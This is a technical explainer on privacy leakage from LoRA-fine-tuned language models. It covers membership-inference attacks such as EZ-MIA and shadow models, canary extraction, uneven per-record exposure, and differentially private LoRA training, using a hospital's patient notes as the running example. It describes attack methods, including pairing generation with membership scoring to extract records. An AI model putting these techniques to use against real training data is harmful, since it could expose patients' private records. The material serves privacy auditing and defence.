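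These points are informative because, at each token, a training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. The increase is about 20 times larger when $p$ is 0.02 than when it is 0.95. Training on a record therefore acts most strongly on tokens the model was getting wrong, and often raises their probability without making them the top guess. An attack that averages over the whole record dilutes this signal with tokens the model would have predicted anyway.

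For each wrong guess, the attacker calculates the change in the correct token's log-probability between the base model and the tuned one. Let $P$ be the sum of all the rises and $N$ the sum of all the falls, counted as a positive number. The score is

$$\text{EZ} = \frac{P}{N}$$

Suppose a record has five wrong guesses, with changes of +0.9, +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. Then $P$ is 1.8, $N$ is 0.6 and the score is 3. A record whose total rises equal its total falls scores 1. Dividing by $N$ stops a record from scoring high just because its probabilities swing widely in both directions.

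The attack runs each record through each model once and needs no training. The researchers compared it with several other attacks on the same LoRA models, all tuned at rank 16. The table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for Llama 2 7B on encyclopedia text and two sets of news articles.

| Attack | WikiText | AG News | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the tuned model | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
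| Fall in loss from the base model | 2.5% | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| SPV-MIA | 5.4% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| EZ-MIA | 9.4% | 46.7% | 17.6% |

SPV-MIA, the best earlier attack, fine-tunes a reference model on text generated by the target model. It needs about 42 passes per record, while EZ-MIA needs two.

The loss attack identified 1.6% of the AG News model's training records, where blind guessing would identify 1%. A developer who ran only that test might well have declared the model safe, yet an attacker with the base model and a better formula could identify nearly half of the records. An attacker with token probabilities but no base model could do little here, since two other attacks of that kind also stayed below 2% on all three datasets.

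A 46.7% rate is less useful to an attacker when training records are rarer among the candidates. Suppose an attacker has notes on 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in a hospital's training data, and the attack works as well as it did on AG News. At 1% false positives, it would flag about 47 of the 100, along with 99 people who were not in the data. At 0.1% false positives, where the measured rate was 14.6%, it would flag only about 15 of the 100, but it would wrongly flag only about 10 others, so most of its flags would be correct.

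### Does LoRA's advantage shrink in larger models?

Ilić and colleagues also tuned three models on XSum with both methods. The table shows the share of training records that EZ-MIA identified at two false positive rates.

| Model | Full, at 1% | LoRA, at 1% | Full, at 0.1% | LoRA, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
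| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

LoRA leaked far less at every model size, which supports using it in practice. But its advantage at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 55-fold in the smallest model to 13-fold and then 6-fold in the larger ones. If that trend continued, LoRA would give much weaker protection in still larger models.

LoRA's relative advantage shrank partly because full fine-tuning already exposed nearly every record in the two larger models, so its leakage had little room to rise as LoRA's did. At 0.1% false positives, LoRA's advantage in Llama 2 was still about 23-fold. The rise in LoRA's own rate from 1.5% to 17.6% is more worrying.

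That rise may be due to adapter size rather than model size, because the researchers kept the rank at 16, which gave larger models larger adapters. Ran and colleagues instead adjusted the rank to keep the number of trained weights about the same. They found that attacks became more successful as models grew to about one billion weights, and less successful as models grew beyond that size.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0001, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. That is about three times the best rate for full fine-tuning and a tenth of the best rate for LoRA, according to estimates by O'Neill and colleagues. The small LoRA model may have leaked so little because it had not learned much. Zhang and colleagues also found that LoRA leaked less than full fine-tuning but lost a good deal of usefulness.

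Results on newer models vary more with the training data than with model size. With rank-16 LoRA on medical research abstracts, EZ-MIA identified 4.6% of training records in Gemma 3 1B, 46.4% in an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 6.5% in Qwen3 14B. On Enron emails, the rates were 1.8%, 3.3% and 3.4%, respectively. The AUC for the DeepSeek model on those emails was 0.886, so the attack separated training records from other records well on average but could identify few with confidence.

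Larger datasets made records harder to detect. When the researchers raised the number of training records for a LoRA-tuned Qwen model from 10,000 to 250,000, the AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724. A small clinic that tunes a model on a few thousand notes may therefore expose its patients more than a national health service would.

### An attacker with similar data

An attacker can use the base model to measure how easy a record was to predict before fine-tuning, but not how much easier it would have become as the model learned the task, even without training on that record. To estimate that, the attacker needs a "shadow" model, fine-tuned in the same way on similar records but not on that one.

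Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attacker on Pythia 1B in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They trained all the methods to a similar validation loss on each dataset, so unequal learning is less likely to explain their results than those of Ilić and colleagues. The table gives the AUC without differential privacy.

| Training data | LoRA, base model | Full, base model | LoRA, shadow model | Full, shadow model |
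|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Books | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Computer code | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Enron emails | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the chat conversations, an attacker with only the base model detected almost no leakage from LoRA but severe leakage from full fine-tuning. This is good evidence that LoRA can reduce leakage even when it learns about as much as full fine-tuning. But the attacker with a shadow model reached an AUC of 0.86 on the same LoRA model, and on the other four datasets LoRA's advantage disappeared. The shadow attack also used a more advanced formula, so the extra data may not fully explain its better results.

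Few real attackers could build such a good shadow model. Marek and colleagues tuned theirs on another part of the same dataset and found that the attack weakened rapidly when the shadow model's data or architecture differed from the target's. Ran and colleagues found that shadow models tuned on a different collection of news generally worked less well than the plain base model. The person best placed to attack a hospital's model this way may be someone inside the same health system, with access to notes in the same format about similar patients.

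### Planting records

The choice of canaries affects membership attacks as well as exposure. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) made canaries by adding a single secret token to the end of ordinary text. A simple loss attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B identified 4.2% of the canaries at a 1% false positive rate when the secret was a random token, and 49.6% when it was a token the model had never seen. These results don't separate LoRA from full fine-tuning.

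The researchers found a difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA when they audited GPT-2 models trained with differential privacy at a stated epsilon of 4. On a set of conversations, the random canaries gave a lower bound on epsilon of 0.05 for both methods, while the new-token canaries raised it to 0.84 for full fine-tuning and 0.74 for LoRA. In a separate comparison, the attack's AUC ranged only from 0.753 to 0.774 across LoRA ranks from 4 to 512, compared with 0.776 for full fine-tuning.

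Those figures suggest that LoRA offers hardly any protection, even at rank 4. However, the LoRA runs also trained the model's embedding table, which turns each token into numbers. GPT-2 uses the same table as its output layer, the part that leaked by far the most when Mireshghallah and colleagues tuned it alone. With the table frozen, as in ordinary LoRA, the new-token canaries gave a bound of only 0.05. The model also learned the task much less well in that run, so freezing the table may not explain the whole drop. Developers who add special tokens to a model often train its embeddings, and a low rank may not offset the privacy risk of doing so.

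Mitchell and colleagues found severe leakage without training the embeddings. They asked Gemma to write emails like Enron's at a high "temperature", a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. The emails began like office correspondence and then became odd or, at the highest settings, nonsensical. The researchers planted the oddest of these ten times each in the training data for the rank-64 run. An attacker with the tuned model and its base could then perfectly distinguish the planted emails from the unused ones.

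A smaller Gemma model was fine-tuned at several ranks, with the learning rate tuned for each. At rank 4, the model best memorised emails that resembled text it was already likely to generate. At higher ranks, it could also memorise more unusual emails. A low rank may therefore protect a string of nonsense better than a fluent clinical note.

Detecting a planted email harms nobody, and few real records appear ten times word for word, so these tests show what an adapter can reveal but not what it reveals about a typical patient. An attacker who wanted to harm patients would do better to tamper with the base model. Ran and colleagues describe an earlier attack, PreCurious, in which the attacker publishes a model modified to leak more after a victim fine-tunes it. Downloading the base model from its original developer is a simple precaution.

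### From membership to text

A successful membership attack doesn't reveal notes the attacker has never seen. Marek and colleagues also tried to extract planted canaries. LoRA resisted extraction with and without differential privacy, even though their membership attack had been almost perfect on most of the same datasets.

Mitchell and colleagues did recover some text by prompting their models with the first 50 tokens of a canary and having them generate the next ten. The models completed more of the planted canaries than of the unused ones, and the most natural-looking emails were the easiest to recover. The team could recover some text even from the fresh copy of Gemma trained only on the tuned model's output.

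Better membership attacks could also make extraction easier. An attacker can generate many texts with a model, then use a membership attack to pick out those most likely to be real training records. Ilić and colleagues suggest EZ-MIA for this second step but haven't tested it. Someone with a downloaded adapter could generate and check millions of texts on their own computers, where the hospital couldn't detect it.

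## Why protection differs from record to record

An attack that fails on nearly every record can still expose a few patients completely. Suppose a hospital tunes a model on 10,000 notes, and an attacker can recognise 100 of them with certainty but can only guess about the other 9,900. Each of the 100 always scores higher than an outside note, and each of the rest does so half the time, so the AUC is

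$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$$

This is very close to chance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, where the problem is easier to see, the attack identifies about 1.1% of the training notes, eleven times as many as blind guessing would. But this figure also depends on how many safe notes are in the training set. If the hospital added 90,000 notes that leaked nothing, the share identified would drop to 0.2% and the AUC to 0.5005, although the same 100 patients would be no safer.

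In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr take this to its extreme. They imagine a "name-and-shame" defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the training data, and nothing else. On a dataset of $|D|$ records, any attack then satisfies

$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

With 50,000 records, the attacker beats guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass the usual tests even though it gives one person no privacy.

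Protection can be nearly as uneven on real data. The same researchers used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small pictures. With so many models, they could measure how often an attack identified each picture as training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of training pictures overall. The rate averaged 63% for the 500 most exposed pictures and reached 99.9% for the most exposed one.

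The 4% is the share of records that an attacker can identify in a model, while the 99.9% is the chance that an attacker identifies one given record, measured over many possible training runs. Differential privacy (DP) limits that chance for every record, but nearly all the published LoRA figures give the share of records identified in a model.

### One method, three datasets

In an experiment by Malekmohammadi and Farnadi, LoRA's protection depended heavily on the data. They tuned GPT-2 small on Enron emails, PubMed medical papers, and newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. They applied LoRA with rank 16 to only the query matrices. The attack compared the tuned model's loss on each record with that of a reference model trained on a separate part of the same dataset.

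| Data and method | Validation perplexity | AUC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, full fine-tuning | 18.49 | 0.876 | 66.3% | 13.0% |
| Enron, LoRA | 19.66 | 0.757 | 40.6% | 8.1% |
| Enron, frozen-A | 21.90 | 0.614 | 16.8% | 4.5% |
| Enron, frozen-A, larger batches | 21.05 | 0.598 | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| PubMed, full fine-tuning | 16.64 | 0.929 | 80.7% | 6.5% |
| PubMed, LoRA | 18.82 | 0.816 | 50.4% | 2.7% |
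| PubMed, frozen-A | 20.85 | 0.546 | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| PubMed, frozen-A, larger batches | 19.95 | 0.486 | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| Penn Treebank, full fine-tuning | 27.70 | 0.963 | 90.5% | 65.8% |
| Penn Treebank, LoRA | 31.18 | 0.961 | 90.0% | 59.9% |
| Penn Treebank, frozen-A | 37.93 | 0.952 | 82.2% | 55.6% |
| Penn Treebank, frozen-A, larger batches | 35.86 | 0.872 | 79.6% | 48.2% |

LoRA cut the AUC by more than 0.11 on the emails and the medical papers, but by only 0.002 on the Penn Treebank. An attacker could still identify 60% of the Penn Treebank training records at a 1% false-positive rate. Weaker learning doesn't explain the difference between the datasets, because LoRA also learned less than full fine-tuning on the Penn Treebank. The researchers don't mention this exception when they discuss their results.

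The experiment used a learning rate of 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.0005 for LoRA, avoiding the mistake of using one rate for both. But LoRA's perplexity was higher on all three datasets, and frozen-A LoRA's was higher still, so part of the fall in leakage on two of them may come from weaker learning. The larger-batch runs are more encouraging because they learned more and leaked less in the same number of steps, with 40 passes in batches of 16 instead of 20 passes in batches of 8.

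The dataset sometimes mattered more than the fine-tuning method. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 8.1% of the emails after LoRA, compared with 6.5% of the medical papers after full fine-tuning.

The last PubMed row looks like a milder version of the hospital example. Its AUC of 0.486 is slightly worse than guessing, but at a 1% false positive rate the attack identified 2.0% of the training records, twice what guessing would. The gap is small and may be partly luck, but a low AUC doesn't rule out a group of exposed records.

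### Noise that shrinks with the gradient

Part of the unevenness may come from the way LoRA disturbs the gradient. With frozen-A LoRA, each step of plain gradient descent changes the merged weights by a multiple of $GA^\top A$, where $G$ is the full gradient. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi rewrite this as the gradient plus "noise":

$$GA^\top A = G + G(A^\top A - I)$$

Take one row $q$ of $G$, and suppose the entries of $A$ have a variance of $1/r$. The noise in coordinate $i$ then has a variance of

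$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\lVert q\rVert^2 + q_i^2\right)$$

For a matrix 768 wide and a rank of 16, a gradient row of length 1 receives noise with a total length of about 7. The noise scales with the gradient, so a row of length 0.01 receives noise of length 0.07, and a row of zeros receives none. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi saw the same scaling between layers of GPT-2, where layers with larger gradients had received more noise after one step.

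Suppose one patient has a rare disease, and only her note contributes to a particular row of the gradient. That row contains her gradient plus noise if her note is in the batch, but is exactly zero otherwise, because the random matrix then has nothing to multiply. The noise therefore helps reveal whether her note was in the batch.

DP-SGD avoids this problem because it adds noise of a fixed size whether or not her note is in the batch. The row contains noise in both cases, so the attacker has to decide whether it also contains a contribution from her note.

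Real notes are rarely the only ones to affect a given row of weights, since most notes change most weights at least slightly, so protection is a matter of degree. A patient with asthma may be well protected because hundreds of similar notes produce a large gradient, and therefore large noise, in the directions her note affects. A patient with an unusual illness gets less protection because fewer notes resemble hers.

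Hu and colleagues quantify this for the simplest case, in which the gradient is a single vector. They prove that a random projection can then give a DP guarantee without added noise, though it can't for the gradient matrices in LoRA. The guarantee depends on the cosine of the angle between the gradients from two neighbouring datasets, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Suppose the other records' gradients add up to a vector of length 10, and one more record adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine is 0.995, so the direction barely changes. If the other records' gradients add up to a length of only 1, the cosine is 0.71 and the change is much easier to detect.

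Even this protection depends on the attacker not knowing $A$. LoRA projects every row of a gradient matrix with the same $A$. Hu and colleagues explain that an attacker who can predict most of the matrix can use that part to learn about the shared randomness, and then uncover the rest. If $A$ is frozen, anyone with the adapter file can read it directly.

Malekmohammadi and Farnadi support their claim that frozen-A LoRA is differentially private with a proof, but the proof excludes the rare-disease example by assumption. It requires the gradient, summed over training, to have some minimum size in every output direction. This condition fails if one row of that gradient is zero without the patient's note. A hospital can't guarantee that the condition will hold for every patient, and it is most likely to fail for those with the most unusual records.

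### What a random subspace keeps

A rank-16 adapter with a frozen $A$ can change each row of a weight matrix only within a 16-dimensional subspace, determined by the random $A$ before training. Any part of a record's gradient outside that subspace has no effect, and how much of the gradient lies inside it depends partly on chance.

For a fixed direction in $m$ dimensions and a random subspace of dimension $r$, the share of squared length that falls inside the subspace follows a beta distribution, with

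$$\text{mean} = \frac{r}{m}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{2r(m-r)}{m^2(m+2)}}$$

For a width of 768 this gives:

| Rank | Mean share kept | Standard deviation | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 70% |
| 16 | 2.1% | 0.7 points | 35% |
| 64 | 8.3% | 1.4 points | 17% |
| 256 | 33% | 2.4 points | 7% |

At rank 16, about 95% of directions keep between 0.9% and 3.7%, a fourfold range. Lowering the rank reduces the average share kept but makes the shares vary more relative to that average, so two equally unusual notes could get quite different protection.

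The effect of randomly drawing $A$ partly averages out over a whole model. GPT-2 small has twelve query matrices, each with its own random $A$. If a note's gradient were spread equally over them, the standard deviation of its average share would fall from 0.7 points to about 0.2. Differences between the notes probably matter more than the draw of $A$.

The calculation also shows that a frozen random $A$, which is chosen independently of the data, keeps on average 2.1% of a note's gradient whether the note is common or rare. This casts doubt on a popular explanation for LoRA's privacy, suggested by Das and colleagues and by Bossy and colleagues, that rare details may fall outside the directions LoRA can use. The explanation could work only if $A$ is trained, because training may turn $A$ towards directions that many records share. None of the studies discussed here measured whether this happens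 at the expense of rare records.

When the entries of $A$ have variance $1/r$, a small step reduces the loss on the record by as much, on average, as the same step of full fine-tuning, even though only 2.1% of the gradient is kept. This is because $A^\top A$ magnifies the part of the gradient inside the subspace by an average factor of $768/16 = 48$, and 48 times 2.1% is about 100%. If $A$ has smaller entries, a higher learning rate can make up the difference.

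Training also repeats the step, and each pass through the data lowers the loss on a note a little further, as long as some of the note's gradient remains inside the subspace. Many different weight changes can usually make a model more likely to write a given note, and only some of them need to lie inside the subspace. In ordinary LoRA, $A$ starts to change after the first step, so the subspace can also shift towards a record that keeps producing a large gradient. The LoRA models of Ran and colleagues fitted their training records more and more closely over ten passes, and continued to do so well after validation perplexity had started to rise.

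### Which records are most exposed

The theory that rare records are most at risk predates LoRA. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considered data with a "long tail" of cases that each occur only once or twice. A model can't learn a general rule from a single example, so it may have to memorise it to handle similar cases later. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, cite this and related work as showing that high accuracy on some kinds of data requires memorisation. A hospital's notes probably have a long tail, since most diseases are rare.

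Aerni and colleagues found the same pattern in images, where the most exposed CIFAR-10 pictures were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land). The nearest equivalent in a hospital might be a note with the wrong diagnosis code, or one describing a disease in a patient of an unusual age for it.

Deleting the most exposed records can leave others more exposed. Carlini and colleagues ranked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often an attack succeeded on them, removed the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models on the rest. Before the removal, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 1.5% of all the training pictures but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were kept. On the new models, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000, because pictures that had seemed ordinary were now unusual compared with the rest.

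Removing a few training pictures could make a particular remaining one easier to attack. For one picture, removing ten carefully chosen others raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%. Removing 25 others made even some of the safest pictures noticeably easier to attack. If a few patients with a rare disease withdraw their notes and the hospital retrains its model, the one patient who stays may become easier to identify. A privacy test run before the withdrawal would no longer describe her risk.

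Limited capacity did not explain the onion effect. The researchers replaced the 5,000 deleted pictures with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from another dataset, which the models would have to memorise. If the deletions had exposed the remaining pictures by freeing capacity, these decoys should have used up that capacity and reduced the exposure. But the remaining pictures stayed about as exposed as they were without the decoys. So a hospital probably can't protect its patients' records by adding randomly labelled decoys to a small adapter's training data.

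Duplicates affect extraction and membership inference differently. Repetition makes a passage much easier to extract, as Bossy and colleagues found with LoRA. But it may make it harder for an attacker to tell whether one particular copy was in the data, since another copy affects the model in nearly the same way. When Carlini and colleagues removed duplicates from CIFAR-10, some of the remaining pictures became significantly easier to detect. This effect does little to protect a patient whose history appears in five notes, because she cares whether any of them was in the data, and five copies affect the model more than one does.

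In language models, protection also varies with a record's length. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues tested two attacks on ClinicalBERT, a model trained on clinical text. Both worked better on passages of 20 to 60 tokens than on passages of 10 to 20, perhaps because longer passages are more distinctive.

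Hayes and colleagues ran the most detailed recent study of individual records. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 140 million weights on about seven million web texts, and estimated each text's chance of detection at different points in training. Texts that the model saw late in training tended to be more exposed, but so did longer texts and those with rarer words. A hospital that trains a model on its notes in date order might therefore expose its latest patients most, although several passes through the data would probably weaken the effect.

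The same team also tested how much exposure depends on chance. They trained a larger model 127 times on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the batches. The AUC hardly changed between runs (0.752 ± 0.007). Yet at a false positive rate of 2%, the attack's decisions on 18% of the training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, with each of these texts classified as a member in about half of the runs. Under a looser definition of instability, the share was 40%.

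So two models with the same average leakage can expose different people. If a hospital tests one model, then retrains with a new seed and releases the second, its list of exposed patients may be partly wrong. Hayes and colleagues stress that this instability also limits the attacker, because a correct guess about a record whose exposure varies between runs may be little more than luck. LoRA adds another source of variation, the random initialisation of $A$.

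None of these studies of individual records used LoRA. The CIFAR-10 work concerns image classifiers, ClinicalBERT is an older kind of language model, and Hayes and colleagues studied pre-training. The pre-training rates may be especially poor guides to fine-tuning, which usually takes several passes through a much smaller dataset and so, as Ilić and colleagues note, leaves a much stronger trace of each record.

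The LoRA studies mostly report averages. Ilić and colleagues describe their work as the first to measure the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning with a high-precision attack, but the rates they report are for whole datasets, not individual records. Ran and colleagues report AUCs, which also combine results across records. Hu and colleagues tracked a single record, but an attacker had designed it, and the model was an image classifier.

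Two results compare kinds of record under LoRA. One concerns the effect of repetition. In the other, Mitchell and colleagues found that a rank-4 model memorised natural-looking emails best. This differs from the pattern for images, where the oddest examples were the most exposed. Only a test on clinical notes could show which pattern holds for patients' records.

Such a test is practical. Aerni and colleagues came close to the rate for their most exposed picture with 64 models instead of 20,000. They planted 500 mislabelled pictures and included each one in the training data for a random half of the models. A hospital could do the same with 64 small adapters and 500 invented notes about rare cases. The main difficulty would be inventing notes as exposed as its most exposed real ones.

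### One ceiling, different costs

Leakage also varies between records under DP. In DP-SGD, a common note that the model already predicts well may have a gradient far below the clipping limit, while an unusual note's gradient exceeds the limit and is scaled down to it. For a single Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives has at most a 25% chance of detecting a record at the limit. The chance is about 1.5% for a record with a tenth of that influence.

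Differential privacy's 25% ceiling applies to every patient, whoever else is in the data, whereas a low average under LoRA alone doesn't limit the risk to any one patient. If other patients withdraw and the hospital retrains with the same settings, the risk to a patient who stays may move closer to the ceiling, but it can't go above it.

Fixed noise can help protect unusual records even when the formal guarantee is too weak to be meaningful. Aerni and colleagues compared five defences that have no guarantee with a version of DP-SGD tuned for accuracy. All six reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. DP-SGD protected the most vulnerable records best, although it added too little noise for a meaningful epsilon. The study didn't test LoRA, so how it would have ranked is unknown.

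However, the noise that hides one patient can also hide what a small group of patients have in common. Suppose training takes 100 steps, each note has a 5% chance of entering each batch, and the clipping limit and the noise multiplier $\sigma$ are both 1. A note enters five batches on average, so it pushes the weights by at most about 5 in its own direction. Over the 100 steps, the noise in that direction builds up to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

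| Notes pushing in the same direction | Largest combined push | In standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 200 |

The model can easily learn what 400 asthma notes share, but it may barely learn what four notes about a rare complication share, because differential privacy hides each of the four. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) describes the general problem. Feldman's argument points to the same problem, because if a model has to memorise rare cases to handle them well, a method that prevents memorisation will do worst on them.

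A hospital that uses DP should therefore check accuracy separately for its smaller groups of patients, since an overall score can hide their losses just as an AUC can hide exposed records. Reducing the noise would help these groups but raise the ceiling on every record's exposure. Collecting more notes about the rare complication, perhaps from other hospitals, would be better. With 40 notes instead of four, the combined push could reach 20 standard deviations, while each note's own push would still be at most 0.5.

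## Training LoRA with differential privacy

A hospital that already tunes its model with LoRA can add differential privacy (DP) by running DP-SGD on the adapter alone. With efficient software, this takes little more computing than ordinary LoRA. It makes the model worse, by about 5 to 11 percentage points in the tests below that measured the drop, so the hospital has to decide how small an epsilon is worth the reduced performance.

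### Clipping and noise on a small adapter

DP-SGD works on an adapter much as it does on a whole model, except that it joins each record's gradients for $B$ and $A$ into one vector before clipping it to length $C$. The frozen weights need no noise, because the private data never change them.

The basic method stores a separate gradient for every record, so training fewer weights saves a lot of memory. A full gradient for GPT-2 small has 124.4 million entries, which take about 500 megabytes at four bytes each, so a batch of 64 records needs about 32 gigabytes. Rank-16 LoRA on the query matrices trains 294,912 weights, so the same batch needs about 75 megabytes. Newer software narrows this gap. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) used a method that clips gradients with much less memory and time than the basic one.

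LoRA also reduces the total noise. With $p$ trained weights, noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ in every coordinate has a length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{p}$. This is about $11{,}150\,\sigma C$ for the full model and $543\,\sigma C$ for the adapter, roughly a twentieth as much. In both cases, one record contributes a gradient no longer than $C$.

*DP-SAPF* (2026), a paper on image generation, includes a theorem that DP-SGD gives the same epsilon and delta for LoRA as for full fine-tuning if the clipping limit, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps are the same. So under standard accounting, LoRA gets the same privacy guarantee as full fine-tuning, but with less total noise.

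Adding less total noise doesn't ensure a better model. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) cites earlier work showing that most of a gradient's magnitude lies in a few directions. This may explain why DP works better in large models than their number of weights would suggest. Much of the extra noise in full fine-tuning may fall in directions that hardly matter.

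The developer can also reduce the effect of the noise by using larger batches, because DP-SGD adds noise once per batch and then divides by the batch size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes very large batches as essential to training a useful private model. The study also raised LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha$ from 32 to 512, to amplify what the adapter had learned without adding noise to the gradients. But $\alpha$ multiplies everything in the adapter, including the noise already there. Each private model took about 24 hours to train on one A100, a graphics processor that many hospitals could afford to rent.

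### When the noise in B and A multiplies

Adding noise to both matrices causes a complication, because the model uses their product. Let $\xi_B$ and $\xi_A$ be the noise that one training step leaves in $B$ and $A$. Leaving out what the model learns in that step, the new product is

$$(B+\xi_B)(A+\xi_A) = BA + \xi_B A + B\xi_A + \xi_B\xi_A$$

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRISM*, calculate how large these terms are. If $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and each noise entry has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the expected squared size of $\xi_B A + B\xi_A$ is

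$$\tau^2\left(d\lVert A\rVert^2 + k\lVert B\rVert^2\right)$$

and that of the product $\xi_B\xi_A$ is $dkr\tau^4$. Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The product of the two noises is tiny if each step is small. If the entries of $A$ have variance $1/r$, its squared size is at most $r\tau^2$ times that of the other noise, or 0.0016% at rank 16 with a $\tau$ of 0.001. A more serious problem is that the noise depends on how the adapter divides its weights between the two matrices. Doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged but doubles the noise that enters through $A$. If the imbalance keeps growing, the noise grows without limit while epsilon stays the same.

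Freezing $A$ removes the product, because the only noise left is $\xi_B A$. This noise still scales with the size of $A$, but that size is now fixed during training. Freezing $A$ also leaves the adapter fewer weights to learn with. Wang and Zhang measured the effect on Gemma 3 4B, using eight language tasks and four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average score, with a delta of 0.00001 for the private models.

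| Method | No DP | Epsilon 6 | Epsilon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-A LoRA | 0.712 | 0.589 | 0.569 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.752 | 0.641 | 0.634 |
| PRISM | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.680 |

Ordinary LoRA did better than frozen-A LoRA at both epsilons, and the gap was larger than without DP. In this experiment, freezing A avoided multiplying the noise in A by the noise in B, but that did not make up for frozen-A LoRA learning less.

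PRISM, the researchers' own method, works on the combined update $BA$ instead. It finds the directions in which a small change to the adapter can move $BA$, then clips each record's gradient and adds noise within those directions. The noise therefore doesn't depend on how the weights are divided between $B$ and $A$. PRISM roughly doubled the time per step, from 9.4 to 18.6 seconds, and used almost no extra memory.

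The method that works best without DP may be a poor choice with it. LoRA-RITE, another way of training both matrices, had the highest score without DP (0.782) and the lowest at an epsilon of 6 (0.490). A hospital should therefore compare methods with DP noise added. The best private score was still 9 points below the best non-private one.

### When a random projection lowers epsilon

LoRA's own randomness gives no finite epsilon, but Hu and colleagues also show in *LoRA and Privacy* that when training adds Gaussian noise, a random low-rank projection can give a smaller epsilon than the same noise alone.

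Let $V$ be the gradient for a layer of width $m$, arranged with $m$ rows. The procedure adds Gaussian noise $\Xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry, then multiplies the result by a random matrix $M = ZZ^\top$, where $Z$ is $m \times r$ with random Gaussian entries. The columns of the output, $M(V+\Xi)$, lie in a random $r$-dimensional subspace. If changing one record changes the gradient by $\Delta V$, an attacker can see only the part of $\Delta V$ inside that subspace.

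Their Theorem 5 turns this idea into a guarantee. For any epsilon and any cut-off $a$ between 0 and 1, one such step is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private with

$$\delta \le T\!\left(\varepsilon,\; \frac{a\lVert\Delta V\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) + s\,\Pr\!\left[\text{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{2},\tfrac{m-r}{2}\right) > a\right]$$

Here $T(\varepsilon, x)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean $x/2$ and variance $x$ falls outside the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and $s$ is the smaller of the gradient's two dimensions. The subspace usually keeps no more than a share $a$ of the squared change, so the noise only has to hide that share. The last term covers the rare draws in which the subspace keeps more. Without a projection, the noise has to hide the whole change, and the bound is $T(\varepsilon, \lVert\Delta V\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$.

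For a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 16, the subspace keeps 2.1% of a fixed direction's squared length on average, but a guarantee must also cover random draws that keep more. Keeping the last term below one in a million requires a cut-off of about 9.4%. The noise then has to hide a change about 31% as long as the original, so for one step it can be roughly a third as large at the same epsilon.

The theorem helps when the rank is far below the width, since a subspace of nearly full dimension keeps nearly all of the gradient. The rank must also be at least of the order of $\log s$, or unlucky draws of the projection become too likely. The proof fixes the projection before comparing the two datasets, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the projection. However, the projection must be drawn independently of the gradient.

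When $A$ is frozen, standard private LoRA projects the gradient and then adds noise to the small result, whereas the theorem covers noise added before the projection. The analysed procedure also differs in clipping the full gradient, which loses much of LoRA's memory saving. In the experiment, it draws a new projection at every step, while frozen-$A$ LoRA keeps the same one throughout. After the first step, frozen-$A$ LoRA's gradients depend on $A$, so the theorem no longer applies directly.

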